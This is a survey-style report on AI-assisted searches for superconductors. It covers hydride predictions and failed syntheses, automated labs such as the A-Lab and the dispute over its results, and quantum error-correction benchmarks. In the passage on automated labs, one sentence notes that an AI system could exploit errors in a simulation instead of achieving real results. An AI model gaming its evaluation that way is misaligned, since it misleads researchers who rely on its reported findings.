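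The resistance dropped sharply in four cells at temperatures between 283 and 298 K, and the highest of these temperatures was at 260 GPa. In two of the cells, it fell to zero within the noise. At 219 GPa, a 9-tesla magnetic field lowered the transition from 296 K to 285 K. X-rays showed metal atoms arranged as predicted, but X-rays detect hydrogen poorly, so the team estimated the hydrogen content from the volume of the crystal. They did not detect the Meissner effect. As they released the pressure, the crystal began to break down at about 194 GPa (nearly two million atmospheres).

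Sven Friedemann, who was on the team that remade LaH10 as films, told Physics World that the data strongly suggest superconductivity. He was less sure that LaSc2H24 was the compound responsible, because the X-ray measurements could have been more comprehensive.

The one published attempt to repeat the result failed. Semenok, Troyan and colleagues (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Superconductivity in P6/mmm-LaSc2H24 and its Experimental Reproducibility*, compressed a lanthanum–scandium alloy to 250–280 GPa and found no trace of superconductivity between 245 and 300 K. Their calculations support a critical temperature above 300 K at 300 GPa, but suggest that the compound's metallic state is only marginally stable. They suspect that success depends on depositing the two metals together. Since Ma's group needed a year to prepare its starting material, one failure using a different method is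 weak evidence against the claim. But 14 months after the announcement, no outside group appears to have confirmed it.

*Review on zero-resistance phenomena in mixed phases* explains that most hydride samples are mixtures, because experimenters often leave parts of a sample incompletely heated to protect the electrical leads from the laser. This makes it hard to tell which compound produced a drop in resistance.

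### Mg2IrH6: a prediction at ambient pressure

All of these hydrides need very high pressure. In *Feasible route to high-temperature ambient-pressure hydride superconductivity* (October 2023), Dolui, Conway and colleagues predicted one that would superconduct at ambient pressure. They generated 226,348 crystals at random, each containing hydrogen and up to two other elements. Filters for stability, metallic behaviour and magnetism left 122, for which they calculated critical temperatures. One type of cubic crystal kept scoring well, so they tried all 4,356 combinations of metals in it. The most promising was Mg2IrH6, made of magnesium, iridium and hydrogen, with a predicted critical temperature of 160 to 175 K.

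Other groups also predicted superconductivity in the same compound, at temperatures ranging from 65 to 170 K, according to *Synthesis of Mg2IrH5* (Hansen, Conway and colleagues, 2024). The compound has a sharp peak in its electron states at the Fermi level, so small changes in the numerical settings change the predicted temperature. Hansen and colleagues say that calculations on finer grids consistently give about 90 to 120 K. Even 65 K would be well above magnesium diboride's 39 K.

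Mg2IrH6 is not the most stable combination of its elements at ambient pressure, so Dolui and colleagues proposed making it from Mg2IrH7, which has one more hydrogen atom per formula unit, held loosely between the clusters of iridium and hydrogen. They calculated that Mg2IrH7 would be stable above 15 GPa. A laboratory could make it at that pressure, then lower the pressure and let the loose hydrogen escape. The researchers also warned that the remaining atoms might form an insulating structure with the same formula as the superconductor.

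Hansen and colleagues, who included several of the theorists, tried this route. They varied the pressure from almost nothing to 28 GPa and heated samples up to 2,500 K. Every time, the main product was Mg2IrH5, an insulator with one hydrogen atom fewer than the target, Mg2IrH6. X-rays could not reliably distinguish the two, because their metal atoms sit in the same places and their crystals have nearly the same volume. The team identified Mg2IrH5 from the frequency at which its iridium–hydrogen bonds stretch.

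The calculations had left out the effect of disorder. In Mg2IrH5, each iridium atom has six places for hydrogen around it and only five are filled. The gap can be in any of the six, and this freedom lowers the crystal's free energy, which determines what forms at a given temperature. For Mg2IrH5, which has eight atoms per formula unit, the gain per atom is

k × T × ln(6) / 8

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K this is 5.8 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). At 1,500 K, well within the range of the experiments, it is 29 meV. Dolui and colleagues had placed Mg2IrH6 only about 10 meV per atom above the hull at 20 GPa, so a term of this size can easily decide which compound forms.

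Higher pressure eventually produced the intermediate, Mg2IrH7. *High-pressure stabilization of Mg2IrH7* (Sinha, Lu and colleagues, February 2026) reported that it forms near 40 GPa, not 15, and is an insulator, as predicted. When the researchers lowered the pressure at room temperature, it lasted until about 20 GPa and then turned back into Mg2IrH5, losing two hydrogen atoms per formula unit instead of one. Resistance measurements showed no metallic stage in between.

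Mg2IrH6 remains unmade more than three years after it was predicted. Chemists have made the compounds with five and seven hydrogen atoms, and Hansen and colleagues calculate that a hydrogen atom placed inside Mg2IrH5 would move into the empty site without an energy barrier. The hard part is getting the atom inside, for which Sinha and colleagues suggest firing hydrogen into the crystal, irradiating it or using electrochemistry. None of these methods gives the atoms time to settle into their preferred arrangement. Intellectual Ventures funded both attempts to make Mg2IrH6, so the negative results come from a group with good reason to want success.

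### The rhodium version

Rhodium sits directly above iridium in the periodic table and behaves similarly. *Superconducting Hydride Mg2RhH6 Experimentally Achieved at Lower Pressure* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reported the first hydride of this kind with the right number of hydrogen atoms. The team made Mg2RhH5 in a large press at 6 GPa, then squeezed it above 30 GPa in a diamond anvil cell and heated it with ammonia borane to add the sixth hydrogen.

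The best sample superconducted at 29 K at 53 GPa, about half the roughly 60 K that the team had calculated for 30 to 50 GPa. Another sample reached about 24 K near 30 GPa. Earlier predictions for the compound ranged from 45 to 59 K. The samples probably account for some of the shortfall. Repeated heating raised one sample's transition temperature from 18 K to 29 K, which Wu and colleagues attribute mainly to more evenly distributed hydrogen. Their evidence for superconductivity is zero resistance that a magnetic field suppresses, and they could not measure how much of the material superconducts.

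Theorists had predicted that Mg2RhH6 would remain stable at ambient pressure, but below about 30 GPa it lost hydrogen and became an insulator. Its calculated energy above the hull is only about 30 meV per atom, close to diamond's energy relative to graphite. Diamond lasts because its carbon atoms would have to break strong bonds to rearrange. Hydrogen atoms are light and move easily through many hydrides, so a hydride with the same energy above the hull is much more likely to decompose. A screen that ranks candidates by this number alone would rate the two materials as equally promising.

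### What machine learning contributed

The table compares the predictions with the results. The successes at very high pressure came from structure-search programs combined with the usual calculation of critical temperature. As far as the published accounts show, none of them depended on machine learning.

| Compound | Predicted | First reported as a superconductor | Predicted Tc | Highest measured Tc | Role of machine learning |
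|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaH6 | 2012 | About 2022 | 220–235 K | 215 K at 172 GPa | None |
| H3S | 2014 | December 2014 | About 205 K | 203 K at 155 GPa | None |
| LaH10 | 2017 | August 2018 | About 280 K | 250–260 K at 170–190 GPa | None |
| LaSc2H24 | 2024 | October 2025 | 296 K at 250 GPa | 298 K at 260 GPa, unconfirmed | None reported |
| Mg2IrH6 | 2023 | Not made | 59–175 K at ambient pressure | – | Stability checks and a later screen |
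| Mg2RhH6 | 2023–2024 | August 2026 | 45–60 K | 29 K at 53 GPa | A later screen |

Dolui and colleagues found the Mg2IrH6 crystal with a random search and DFT. For follow-up calculations, they trained a machine-learning surrogate model of the forces between its atoms, and used it to look for competing compounds and to simulate how hydrogen moves through the crystal.

Cerqueira, Fang and colleagues (2024) relied more heavily on machine learning in *Searching Materials Space for Hydride Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*. Their model initially predicted hydrides badly because its training data contained almost none with high critical temperatures. They added some by hand, retrained the model, and used it to scan more than 150,000 compounds. After checking the best candidates with full calculations, they listed 54 hydrides with critical temperatures above 20 K. The list included Mg2IrH6 at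 59 K and Mg2RhH6 at 54 K, but members of the team had already predicted both without this screen. The model added other candidates, most of them also above the hull.

That matters because the successful high-pressure predictions were for compounds that were the most stable, or nearly so, at the pressure where experimenters made them. Heating such a mixture drives it towards the target. The ambient-pressure candidates are only metastable, and heating tends to turn the mixture into something else. Faster searching adds more such candidates without making any of them easier to prepare. AI could help more by reducing the computation needed to include temperature and disorder in the stability calculation, which might have helped Hansen and colleagues anticipate the problem with Mg2IrH5 before they began.

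The waits of one to ten years also make the method look better than it is, because they come mostly from predictions that worked. Theorists have proposed many hydrides that nobody has made yet, so the waits for those are unknown. The record is poor at ambient pressure, where the highest measured critical temperature that Cerqueira and colleagues mention for a hydride is 16.6 K, in a palladium-copper alloy that experimenters studied in the 1970s.

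### How long it takes to reject a false claim

In October 2020 Ranga Dias's group reported in Nature that a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen superconducts at 288 K and 267 GPa. Within two months, outside physicists were questioning the data in a paper cited by *Absence of magnetic evidence for superconductivity in hydrides under high pressure* (2021). Theorists also looked for a crystal that could explain the result. A search of the most stable structures, cited by *High-temperature superconductivity in hydrides* (2022), found no support for conventional superconductivity at room temperature. But few laboratories could reach the pressure needed to test the claim, and any failed attempt could have been due to an error in making the compound.

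Nature retracted the paper in September 2022, nearly two years after publishing it. Diamond anvil cells add a large background signal to magnetic measurements, and the decisive problem was that the group had subtracted it by a non-standard method that the paper did not describe. Critics could establish this only by examining the underlying data.

Dias's second claim was for a material that needed far less pressure, and other groups tested it much faster. In March 2023 his group reported superconductivity at 294 K and 1 GPa in lutetium hydride containing nitrogen. About a week later, a group at Nanjing University posted measurements of a similar compound that showed no such superconductivity. Dias's supporters could still argue that the two materials differed, and the paper was not retracted until November. In 2024 an investigation commissioned by his employer, the University of Rochester,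 concluded that he had committed research misconduct, which he denies.

Most specialists rejected LK-99 within a month. The ingredients were cheap, the recipe was public, and the test needed no diamond anvils, so dozens of groups could try it at once. A copper sulphide impurity explained the drop in resistance. Ordinary magnetism could make samples partly float above a magnet, which had seemed to show the Meissner effect. Researchers at a Max Planck Institute in Stuttgart then grew pure LK-99 crystals, without the copper sulphide, and found that they were insulators with resistances of millions of ohms.

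A genuine superconductor at ambient pressure should be similarly quick to confirm if the recipe is simple. Claims at 260 GPa will take longer to confirm until magnetic measurements at such pressures become routine. Physics Magazine describes a promising method that uses defects in the diamond as tiny magnetic sensors inside the cell. A group using it reported electrical and magnetic signs of superconductivity together in a cerium hydride.

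### From the first cuprate to commercial wire

A newly confirmed superconductor is still a long way from practical use. Researchers discovered the first cuprate superconductor in 1986 and the yttrium cuprate, YBCO, in 1987. Companies were selling wire made from a related bismuth cuprate by about 2000. YBCO tape went on sale in about 2006, nearly two decades after the material's discovery.

Much of that time went into getting the material to carry enough current. Every superconductor has a critical current, above which resistance returns. In cuprates, the boundaries between crystal grains limit this current. In 1988 researchers at IBM showed that the critical current across a boundary falls steeply as the angle between the two grains increases, and an angle of 10 to 15 degrees can reduce it by about nine-tenths. An ordinary lump of YBCO contains grains pointing in every direction, so it can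 carry little current without resistance, however high its critical temperature.

Wire makers had to line up the grains over hundreds of metres. Bismuth cuprate has flat grains that align when manufacturers pack the powder into silver tubes and roll them into tape. YBCO does not align this way, so manufacturers coat a metal strip with thin layers that have the right crystal orientation, then grow a film of YBCO about a micrometre thick on top.

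The metal strip also helps with brittleness. Cuprates are ceramics that crack if they stretch by even 1 percent, but a magnet or cable has to survive winding, cooling and strong magnetic forces. Most hospital scanners still use niobium-titanium, which superconducts only below about 10 K, because manufacturers can draw it into wire almost as easily as copper. Niobium-tin works up to 18 K but is brittle, so engineers use it mainly where they need stronger fields.

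Buyers compare wires by the cost of carrying 1,000 amperes over one metre. A tape that costs $40 a metre and carries 200 amperes costs $200 by this measure. Doubling the critical current halves that cost, even if the critical temperature stays the same. The critical current also falls to zero as the wire warms to its critical temperature, so a material with a critical temperature of 300 K would carry very little current at 295 K. Useful wire at room temperature would need a critical temperature well above room temperature.

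The delay can be shorter than two decades. Companies were producing magnesium diboride wire about five years after its superconductivity was discovered in 2001, partly because its grain boundaries hardly obstruct the current. The hydrides that superconduct near room temperature have a much more basic problem. According to *Superconducting Lithium Hydride in a Chemical Capacitor Setup*, the superconducting part of a sample typically has a volume below 10⁻⁵ cubic millimetres. A kilometre of wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre would need as much material as 100 billion such samples, and manufacturers would have to keep all of it at more than a million atmospheres.

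## Automated laboratories and the speed of experiments

Chemists can make many materials, including most cuprates, by heating a few powders in a furnace, which is far easier than making hydrides at two million atmospheres. Several organisations are building laboratories in which robots do this work day and night. A laboratory that made and tested thousands of compounds a year could work through lists of AI-predicted candidates that would take a small human team a century or more.

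### How an automated laboratory works

The best-documented example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe its first campaign, which lasted 17 days. The laboratory repeats a loop of six steps:

1. Choose a target. The team began with compounds in the Materials Project that nobody was known to have made and that DFT placed on the hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. Of the 146 that should also survive in air, they picked 57 for which they could easily get the ingredients.
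2. Plan a recipe. A model trained on 33,343 published recipes finds known materials similar to the target and suggests the same starting powders. A second model suggests a temperature.
3. Mix and heat. Robots weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol, dry the slurry and load the samples into four furnaces, which hold up to eight each.
4. Measure. Another robot grinds the product and puts it in an X-ray diffractometer. The layers of atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays at particular angles, so each compound gives its own pattern of peaks.
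5. Interpret. Neural networks compare the peaks with those of known and predicted crystals and estimate how much of each compound the sample contains.
6. Try again. If the target makes up no more than half of the sample, a program proposes another recipe.

The retry program is based on the assumption that solids react two at a time. It repeats the failed recipe at a temperature 300°C lower to identify the compounds that form along the way, then searches for ingredients that avoid forming the unhelpful ones. For example, a calcium iron phosphate formed poorly because the mixture first turned into two very stable phosphates, leaving little energy to drive further reaction. Different ingredients led through another intermediate compound and raised the yield by about 70 percent. The program also stores every reaction observed, which can rule out up to 80 percent of the possible recipes for a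 target without testing them.

### Steps that robots cannot hurry

The table gives the time for each step. The first six rows describe the A-Lab, using 900°C as an example furnace temperature. The last two describe the University of Florida experiments in which Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 predicted compounds by hand.

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing powders | 9 minutes | The mixing machine |
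| Heating to 300°C | 2.3 hours | Phosphates must react before they evaporate |
| Heating from 300 to 900°C | 40 minutes | The furnace |
| Holding at 900°C | 4 hours | Atoms move slowly through solids |
| Cooling | Natural cooling to 100°C, then 10 minutes | Heat loss |
| X-ray scan | 8 minutes | The diffractometer |
| Arc melting an alloy | 3 to 5 melts of 15 to 30 seconds | Handling between melts |
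| Annealing an alloy at 1,000°C | 1 week | Atoms move slowly through solids |

A sample in the A-Lab spends about seven hours being heated and held at temperature, compared with 17 minutes being mixed and scanned. Robots mainly save the time a sample would otherwise spend waiting for a person, especially at night, and they can handle many samples at once. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day, while its diffractometer could have scanned 180 a day. More furnaces would therefore have produced more samples, but would not have shortened a series of attempts in which each recipe depends on the last. The laboratory tried about six recipes per target, and running six in a row takes at least 42 hours of heating, plus cooling.

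Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Automation does not make a four-hour hold 100 times shorter, so most of that gain must come from running samples in parallel and around the clock. The lab still needs human help. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the system wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix the problem remotely.

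Shortening the hold can make samples less pure. Szymanski and colleagues say that many of their samples contained by-products, probably because the reactions had not finished. Eleven of the 17 targets they failed to make involved slow reactions, and the team later obtained two of these by regrinding the samples by hand and heating them to higher temperatures. In Florida, a week of annealing raised the purity of two of the three new compounds, but all three were recognisable straight after melting. A laboratory could therefore skip annealing on a first pass and save it for the interesting samples.

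Some kinds of work hardly fit into such a loop. Growing large single crystals takes a lot of trial and error, which is one reason Di Gianluca and colleagues chose arc melting. Ma's group assembled its high-pressure hydride samples by hand, and no automated laboratory described here works at such pressures. Testing for superconductivity is also slow, because somebody has to cool the sample and measure it over a range of temperatures, which typically takes hours. The A-Lab had no equipment for this in its first campaign.

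Aspuru-Guzik (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, argues that lack of flexibility is now the bottleneck, because an automated laboratory can run only the procedures its engineers built it for. The A-Lab's first campaign, for example, accepted only oxides, phosphates and a few similar types of compound, and excluded rare and toxic elements. These limits would have excluded all ten of the superconductors that AI helped to choose, which are alloys and borides, and the record-holding cuprate, which contains mercury. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version the Berkeley group has since built inside a nitrogen-filled box, for powders that air would spoil. Aspuru-Guzik proposes an AI system that designs and configures the laboratory itself, which has so far been validated on making quantum dots, tiny semiconductor crystals.

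### What the A-Lab made

In November 2023, the Berkeley team first published its results in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. The following year, Chemistry World covered a critique that concluded the laboratory had discovered no new materials.

The dispute was mostly about disorder, in which two metals share crystal sites that are listed separately in a DFT database. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can differ by only a few faint peaks. Di Gianluca and colleagues write that the critics, Leeman and colleagues, found that about two thirds of the reported compounds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted ones. Chemists had already reported most of the rest.

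In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues on the Berkeley team explain that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and they replace the word with "inorganic" in the paper's title. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 successes and finding four others inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which leaves 57 targets. They still count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, but Di Gianluca and colleagues do not.

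The corrected result is evidence that robots can use published chemical knowledge to make about two target powders a day, but it is weak evidence that they can make unfamiliar materials that quickly. Recipes copied from the literature produced 30 of the 36 successes, and they worked better when the target closely resembled a known material. Only 30 percent of individual recipes worked, even though chemists had already made close relatives of most of the targets.

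Checking whether a compound is new is hard, even for careful groups. The A-Lab team relied partly on the Materials Project's label for compounds that exist only in theory. Di Gianluca and colleagues found that label on YSnCu, even though the main database of measured crystal structures lists the compound. After their own experiments, they searched the literature more thoroughly and discovered that three of the compounds they had made were already known. They also describe a group that made seven of 16 predicted compounds and then reported that six were already known.

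### GNoME's predicted crystals

The A-Lab team checked the stability of its targets against a second database, from Google DeepMind. In 2023 DeepMind also published GNoME, a search in which neural networks estimate the energies of candidate crystals and DFT checks the promising ones. Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs* reports that GNoME found 2.2 million new structures and identified 380,000 of them as stable. At the A-Lab's original pace of 57 targets in 17 days, attempting all 380,000 would take about 310 years.

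The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the collection and, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Their criticism concerns predictions, while the A-Lab dispute concerns samples, but disorder causes trouble in both cases. Roughly half of the measured structures in the main database have some disorder, and a known, disordered compound can look new when it is listed as a perfectly ordered crystal.

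For superconductors, usefulness is the bigger problem. Screening for stability is a helpful first filter, but it doesn't predict critical temperature. The ElementsClaw team took the composition of one of their superconductors, Zr4VRe7, from GNoME's list, but they had to predict its superconductivity with their own model.

### Newer laboratories

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led GNoME, left DeepMind and founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with Liam Fedus, one of the creators of ChatGPT. The company's launch statement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), lists high-temperature superconductors as a goal. Its first laboratory mixes and heats powders. In September 2026 the company released Neon, a language model trained on the laboratory's own data to read X-ray patterns. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Neon outperforms GPT-6 Astra on Periodic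 Labs' own benchmark. Neon is progress in interpreting experiments, but the company does not appear to have published a new superconductor or said how many samples it makes.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain in 2026, where robots would make and measure hundreds of materials a day. It gave ambient superconductors as an example of what such work could find. Google DeepMind writes in a job advertisement that it "is establishing" the laboratory, so the daily figure is still a plan.

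Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, a start-up that works on biology, chemistry and materials, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited", not limited by the number of experiments. Cubuk thinks nearly the opposite about superconductors. He told Latitude Media that nobody is likely to reason their way to a much better one, and he guesses that some undiscovered law limits how well anyone can predict beyond what they have already seen. The history of the field favours Cubuk, since theory predicted neither the cuprates nor the iron-based superconductors. But the AI systems Beam has in mind would be more capable than any theorist in that history.

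Governments are also paying for such laboratories. The Genesis Mission, a US federal programme for AI in science, has awarded a project on automated catalyst discovery to SLAC, a national laboratory in California (SLAC, 2026). The awards, made only two months ago, also give SLAC a part in eight other projects, some of them on quantum materials.

In *Auto-Synthesis*, the University of Wisconsin's Kube Lab advertises automatic arc melting of more than 100 compositions a week. This is a smaller development, but it is the most relevant to the superconductors that laboratories have already made, because all three teams that made AI-chosen superconductors used arc melting.

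| Laboratory | Status | Throughput | New superconductors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, Berkeley | Running | 21 recipes a day in 2023 | None |
| Kube Lab, Wisconsin | Advertised as available | More than 100 compositions a week | None |
| Periodic Labs | Running | Not published | None |
| Google DeepMind, Britain | Being set up | Hundreds of materials a day planned | None |
| Lila Sciences | Running | Not published for materials | None |
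| Genesis Mission, SLAC | Funded in October 2026 | Not published | None |

None of these laboratories has published a critical temperature for a superconductor that it discovered.

### From making samples to understanding them

A filter like BEE-NET might leave about 9,500 candidates to test in order to find one very rare superconductor. If 100 compositions a week became normal, a laboratory could test them all in less than two years instead of nearly two centuries. This assumes that the compounds can form in an arc furnace and that the laboratory can measure them as quickly as it makes them.

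Interpretation of the data is already falling behind. Fedus says that Periodic's small laboratory had barely started when its scientists complained that they could not make sense of all the data. Cubuk says that robots now mix powders routinely, and that automating the interpretation of the results is harder. At the A-Lab, robots made the samples in 17 days, but the argument about what they had made lasted more than two years.

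Better software can solve only part of this, since some X-ray patterns do not contain the information needed to check a predicted structure. Di Gianluca and colleagues made two alloys of aluminium, iron and cobalt in which the predicted arrangement of iron and cobalt would produce extra peaks. But iron and cobalt scatter X-rays so similarly that these peaks would have at most 0.04 percent of the intensity of the strongest one. Neither a person nor a neural network could tell from such a pattern whether the prediction was right, so testing it would require a different instrument.

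A search for superconductors has an advantage here because a laboratory can test for superconductivity first. It could cool every sample, check its magnetic response and identify the compound only in the few that respond. Eremets's group found superconductivity in hydrogen sulphide this way, well before anyone knew which compound was responsible. Cubuk adds that an AI system can exploit errors in a simulation but would find it hard to cheat on a measured critical temperature. Measurements can still mislead, as the copper sulphide in LK-99 showed, so the laboratory would need to measure both magnetic response and resistance.

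This approach does not work for failures, because researchers have to identify a sample before they can use a negative result from it. In the Florida experiments, 26 of the 34 samples did not clearly contain the predicted compound or another ordered version of it. If a laboratory cooled those 26 and found no superconductivity, it would have learned little about the predictions, because it would have tested other materials.

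### Whether failed experiments improve predictions

Properly identified failures can be valuable because scientists seldom publish them. They also helped during the A-Lab's own campaign, where the retry program improved the yield for nine targets, including six that recipes from the literature had failed to produce at all.

Failures can also expose errors in the calculations. Every attempt to make La5Mn5O16 produced another lanthanum manganese oxide, LaMnO3, instead. DFT had placed LaMnO3 0.12 eV per atom above the hull, although chemists make it routinely. If DFT had given LaMnO3 an energy low enough to match its stability, La5Mn5O16 would not have looked stable, and the team could have left it off the list. Correcting the energy of LaMnO3 can also improve the predictions for every other compound that competes with it.

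Collecting enough detail is awkward, however. A published recipe leaves out many things that may have affected the result, and Periodic Labs wants to record the purpose and procedure of each experiment along with its outcome. Fedus says the scientists disliked wearing cameras in the laboratory, so the company switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

So far, the published lessons from failed runs concern which compounds form, mostly in familiar families such as oxides and alloys. Improving predictions of critical temperature would take thousands of identified samples that someone had also cooled and measured, including those that did not superconduct. Cuprates and their relatives would be a good place to start because powder laboratories can make many of them, small changes in composition, which robots could make systematically, strongly affect their critical temperatures, and no calculation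 reliably predicts those temperatures. Hydrides would benefit less, because a furnace open to the air drives hydrogen out of most of them.

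## Building quantum hardware, and what AI speeds up there

Each version of a quantum processor builds on the last, so engineers cannot run their experiments side by side as an automated materials laboratory can. How much time AI saves therefore depends heavily on whether it can shorten the cycle of designing, building and measuring a processor.

### The Willow experiment

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024) was the first clear demonstration that logical errors fall as a code grows. The team stored one logical qubit in surface codes of three sizes on Willow, a chip with 105 superconducting qubits. The largest code, with distance 7, used 101 qubits. Of these, 49 held the data, 48 checked for errors, and four dealt with leakage, which happens when a qubit leaves the two states that represent 0 and 1.

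The team prepared a known logical state, ran up to 250 rounds of checks, and then read the logical qubit to see whether the decoder had tracked it correctly. For comparison, they ran nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on different parts of the same chip and averaged the results. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 each time the distance increased by two, reaching 0.143 percent per round at distance 7. When the team deliberately added errors, the advantage of the larger codes shrank and eventually reversed, as theory predicts when physical error rates exceed the threshold.

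The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in it. But after 1,000 rounds, or about a millisecond, the stored value would be wrong 47 percent of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

The neural decoder contributed little to the success. The suppression factor Λ was 2.14 with it and 2.04 with a conventional decoder, so larger codes had lower error rates with either one. Google Quantum AI attributes the qubits' longer lifetimes to better fabrication and circuit design.

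To look for rare errors, the team ran a second test on a similar 72-qubit chip, using a simpler code that corrects only one kind of error, which let them reach distance 29. Six times in 5.5 hours, a burst of errors struck roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and nobody knew why. Earlier chips had suffered a different kind of burst about every ten seconds, which engineers eliminated by changing the junctions in the circuits. The new bursts kept the error rate from falling below about one error in ten billion rounds, even when the code was made larger. No simulation had predicted them, so a search program working from the known error sources would not have designed a chip to avoid them.

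### Results since Willow

By November 2025 Google had nearly halved Willow's error rate at distance 7, to 0.077 percent per round. The largest advance since then came from trapped ions. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) used Helios, a Quantinuum machine with 98 barium ions as qubits. Helios can bring any two ions together, which suits the colour code, a relative of the surface code that needs only 73 qubits at distance 7. The error rate per round was 0.055 percent at distance 3, 0.0038 percent at distance 5 and 0.0005 percent at distance 7, falling by a factor of about 12 at each step.

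The last figure comes from three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from three to nine in a million. Even so, it is about 150 times lower than Google's. Better physical qubits explain much of the difference. About one two-qubit gate in 1,300 goes wrong in Helios, compared with about one in 300 in the original Willow experiment. The Helios team also used lasers to return leaked ions to their proper states, which cut the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. The two neural decoders they tried gave a Λ of only 7 and 8. The factor of 12 came from a conventional decoder that is too slow to use during a calculation.

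If Λ stayed at 12, an error rate of one in ten billion would require distance 17 and 433 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 5,201 at the figures from the 2024 Willow experiment. But a round on Helios lasts milliseconds, compared with about a microsecond on Willow, so the same calculation would run thousands of times more slowly. The 433-qubit estimate also assumes that ions have no rare bursts of errors of their own, and 580,000 rounds are far too few to rule those out.

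IBM has had more trouble with uneven quality. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) describes surface codes on IBM's Nighthawk chip with less than 1 percent error per round at distances 3 and 5. The chip's average component is good enough for larger codes to help, but a few poor qubits cancel much of the benefit. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that errors did fall with distance on the same processor, in selected rectangular patches that grew in only one direction.

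Neutral-atom machines lead in number of qubits. *Quantum error correction with the toric code* (2026) cites an array of 6,100 atomic qubits. According to the review *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), the company Atom Computing announced in June 2026 that its logical error rate falls as it adds atoms, the first such result over repeated rounds of error correction on neutral-atom hardware.

| Type of qubit | Machine | Physical qubits | Lowest logical error per round | Λ | Time per round |
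|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting | Google's Willow | 105 | 770 in a million | 2.14 (in 2024) | About a microsecond |
| Trapped ions | Quantinuum's Helios | 98 | 5 in a million | 12 | Milliseconds |
| Neutral atoms | Atom Computing's | More than 1,200 | Falls as atoms are added | – | About a millisecond |

### From storing a qubit to calculating with it

All these figures are for storing a logical qubit. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) warns that logical gates, preparing special states and moving information usually cause more errors than storage does. Quantinuum's press release describes the Helios result as five errors in a million "operations", but Lavasani and colleagues measured rounds of storage. For gates between two logical qubits at distance 5, they found 70 errors per million gates. At that rate, a sequence of about 10,000 gates has an even chance of finishing without an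 error. Two logical qubits at distance 7 would need 146 ions, more than Helios has.

Those were also the easy gates, from a limited set called Clifford gates that an ordinary computer can simulate. Useful algorithms also need T or Toffoli gates. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* gives an error rate of about 2,600 in a million for logical T gates in an earlier Quantinuum experiment. The best published circuits for breaking RSA-2048 use about a billion Toffoli gates.

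Superconducting chips are further behind on logical operations. A team at Zhejiang University performed operations between two distance-3 logical qubits (*A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations*, 2026). Error rates were about 3 to 4 percent per round, even after the team discarded runs with leakage.

Companies often advertise how many logical qubits they have, but this number can mislead. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, explains that Infleqtion made 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms with a code that can detect errors but not correct them. The operator has to throw away any run in which the code detects an error. If it detected an error in 1 percent of rounds, only about one run in 23,000 would survive 1,000 rounds.

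The largest calculations are still modest for the same reason. Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026) reports that Quantinuum and JPMorganChase ran an optimisation algorithm on 12 logical qubits, using 97 ions and 2,132 physical two-qubit gates, but did not establish fault tolerance for the whole calculation. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a larger run this autumn on 70 error-corrected logical qubits, with a result that no supercomputer could check in a reasonable time. The count of 70 does not show how much longer a calculation those qubits could support unless the error rate per logical gate is also known.

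### Where the time goes in building a processor

Engineers design and fabricate a superconducting chip, mount and wire it, cool it to a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero, then calibrate and test it. Companies seldom publish how long each step takes. In the table, the figures for fabrication and cooling are rough typical values, and the others come from particular experiments.

| Step | Duration | What mainly limits it |
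|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Not published | Simulation and engineers' judgement |
| Fabrication | Weeks to months | Manufacturing and materials defects |
| Mounting and wiring | Not published | Space in the refrigerator, suppliers and money |
| Cooling | A day or more | Cryogenics |
| Calibration of 112 qubits | 18–24 hours by hand, 4.7 hours with an AI agent | Measurement and interpretation |
| Test for rare errors | 5.5 hours for Willow's bursts | How seldom the errors occur |

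Design and calibration are the steps that most resemble a search. An engineer can simulate a proposed circuit's electromagnetic behaviour and score the result, so AI should be able to help with design. But the simulation leaves out microscopic defects in the materials, which differ from chip to chip and drift over time. The Willow team had to forecast these defects' frequencies and tune their qubits to avoid them.

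Fabrication can speed up without AI. Koetsier reports in *IBM* that IBM shortened its development cycle by moving to 300-millimetre wafers, the size ordinary chip factories use. Trapped-ion and neutral-atom qubits have no fabrication defects because all atoms of one isotope are identical, but their builders depend on lasers, optics and vacuum chambers, which take time to buy and align.

AI might suggest a layout with fewer cables for a chip with hundreds of thousands of qubits, but someone would still have to make the connectors and pay for the refrigerators.

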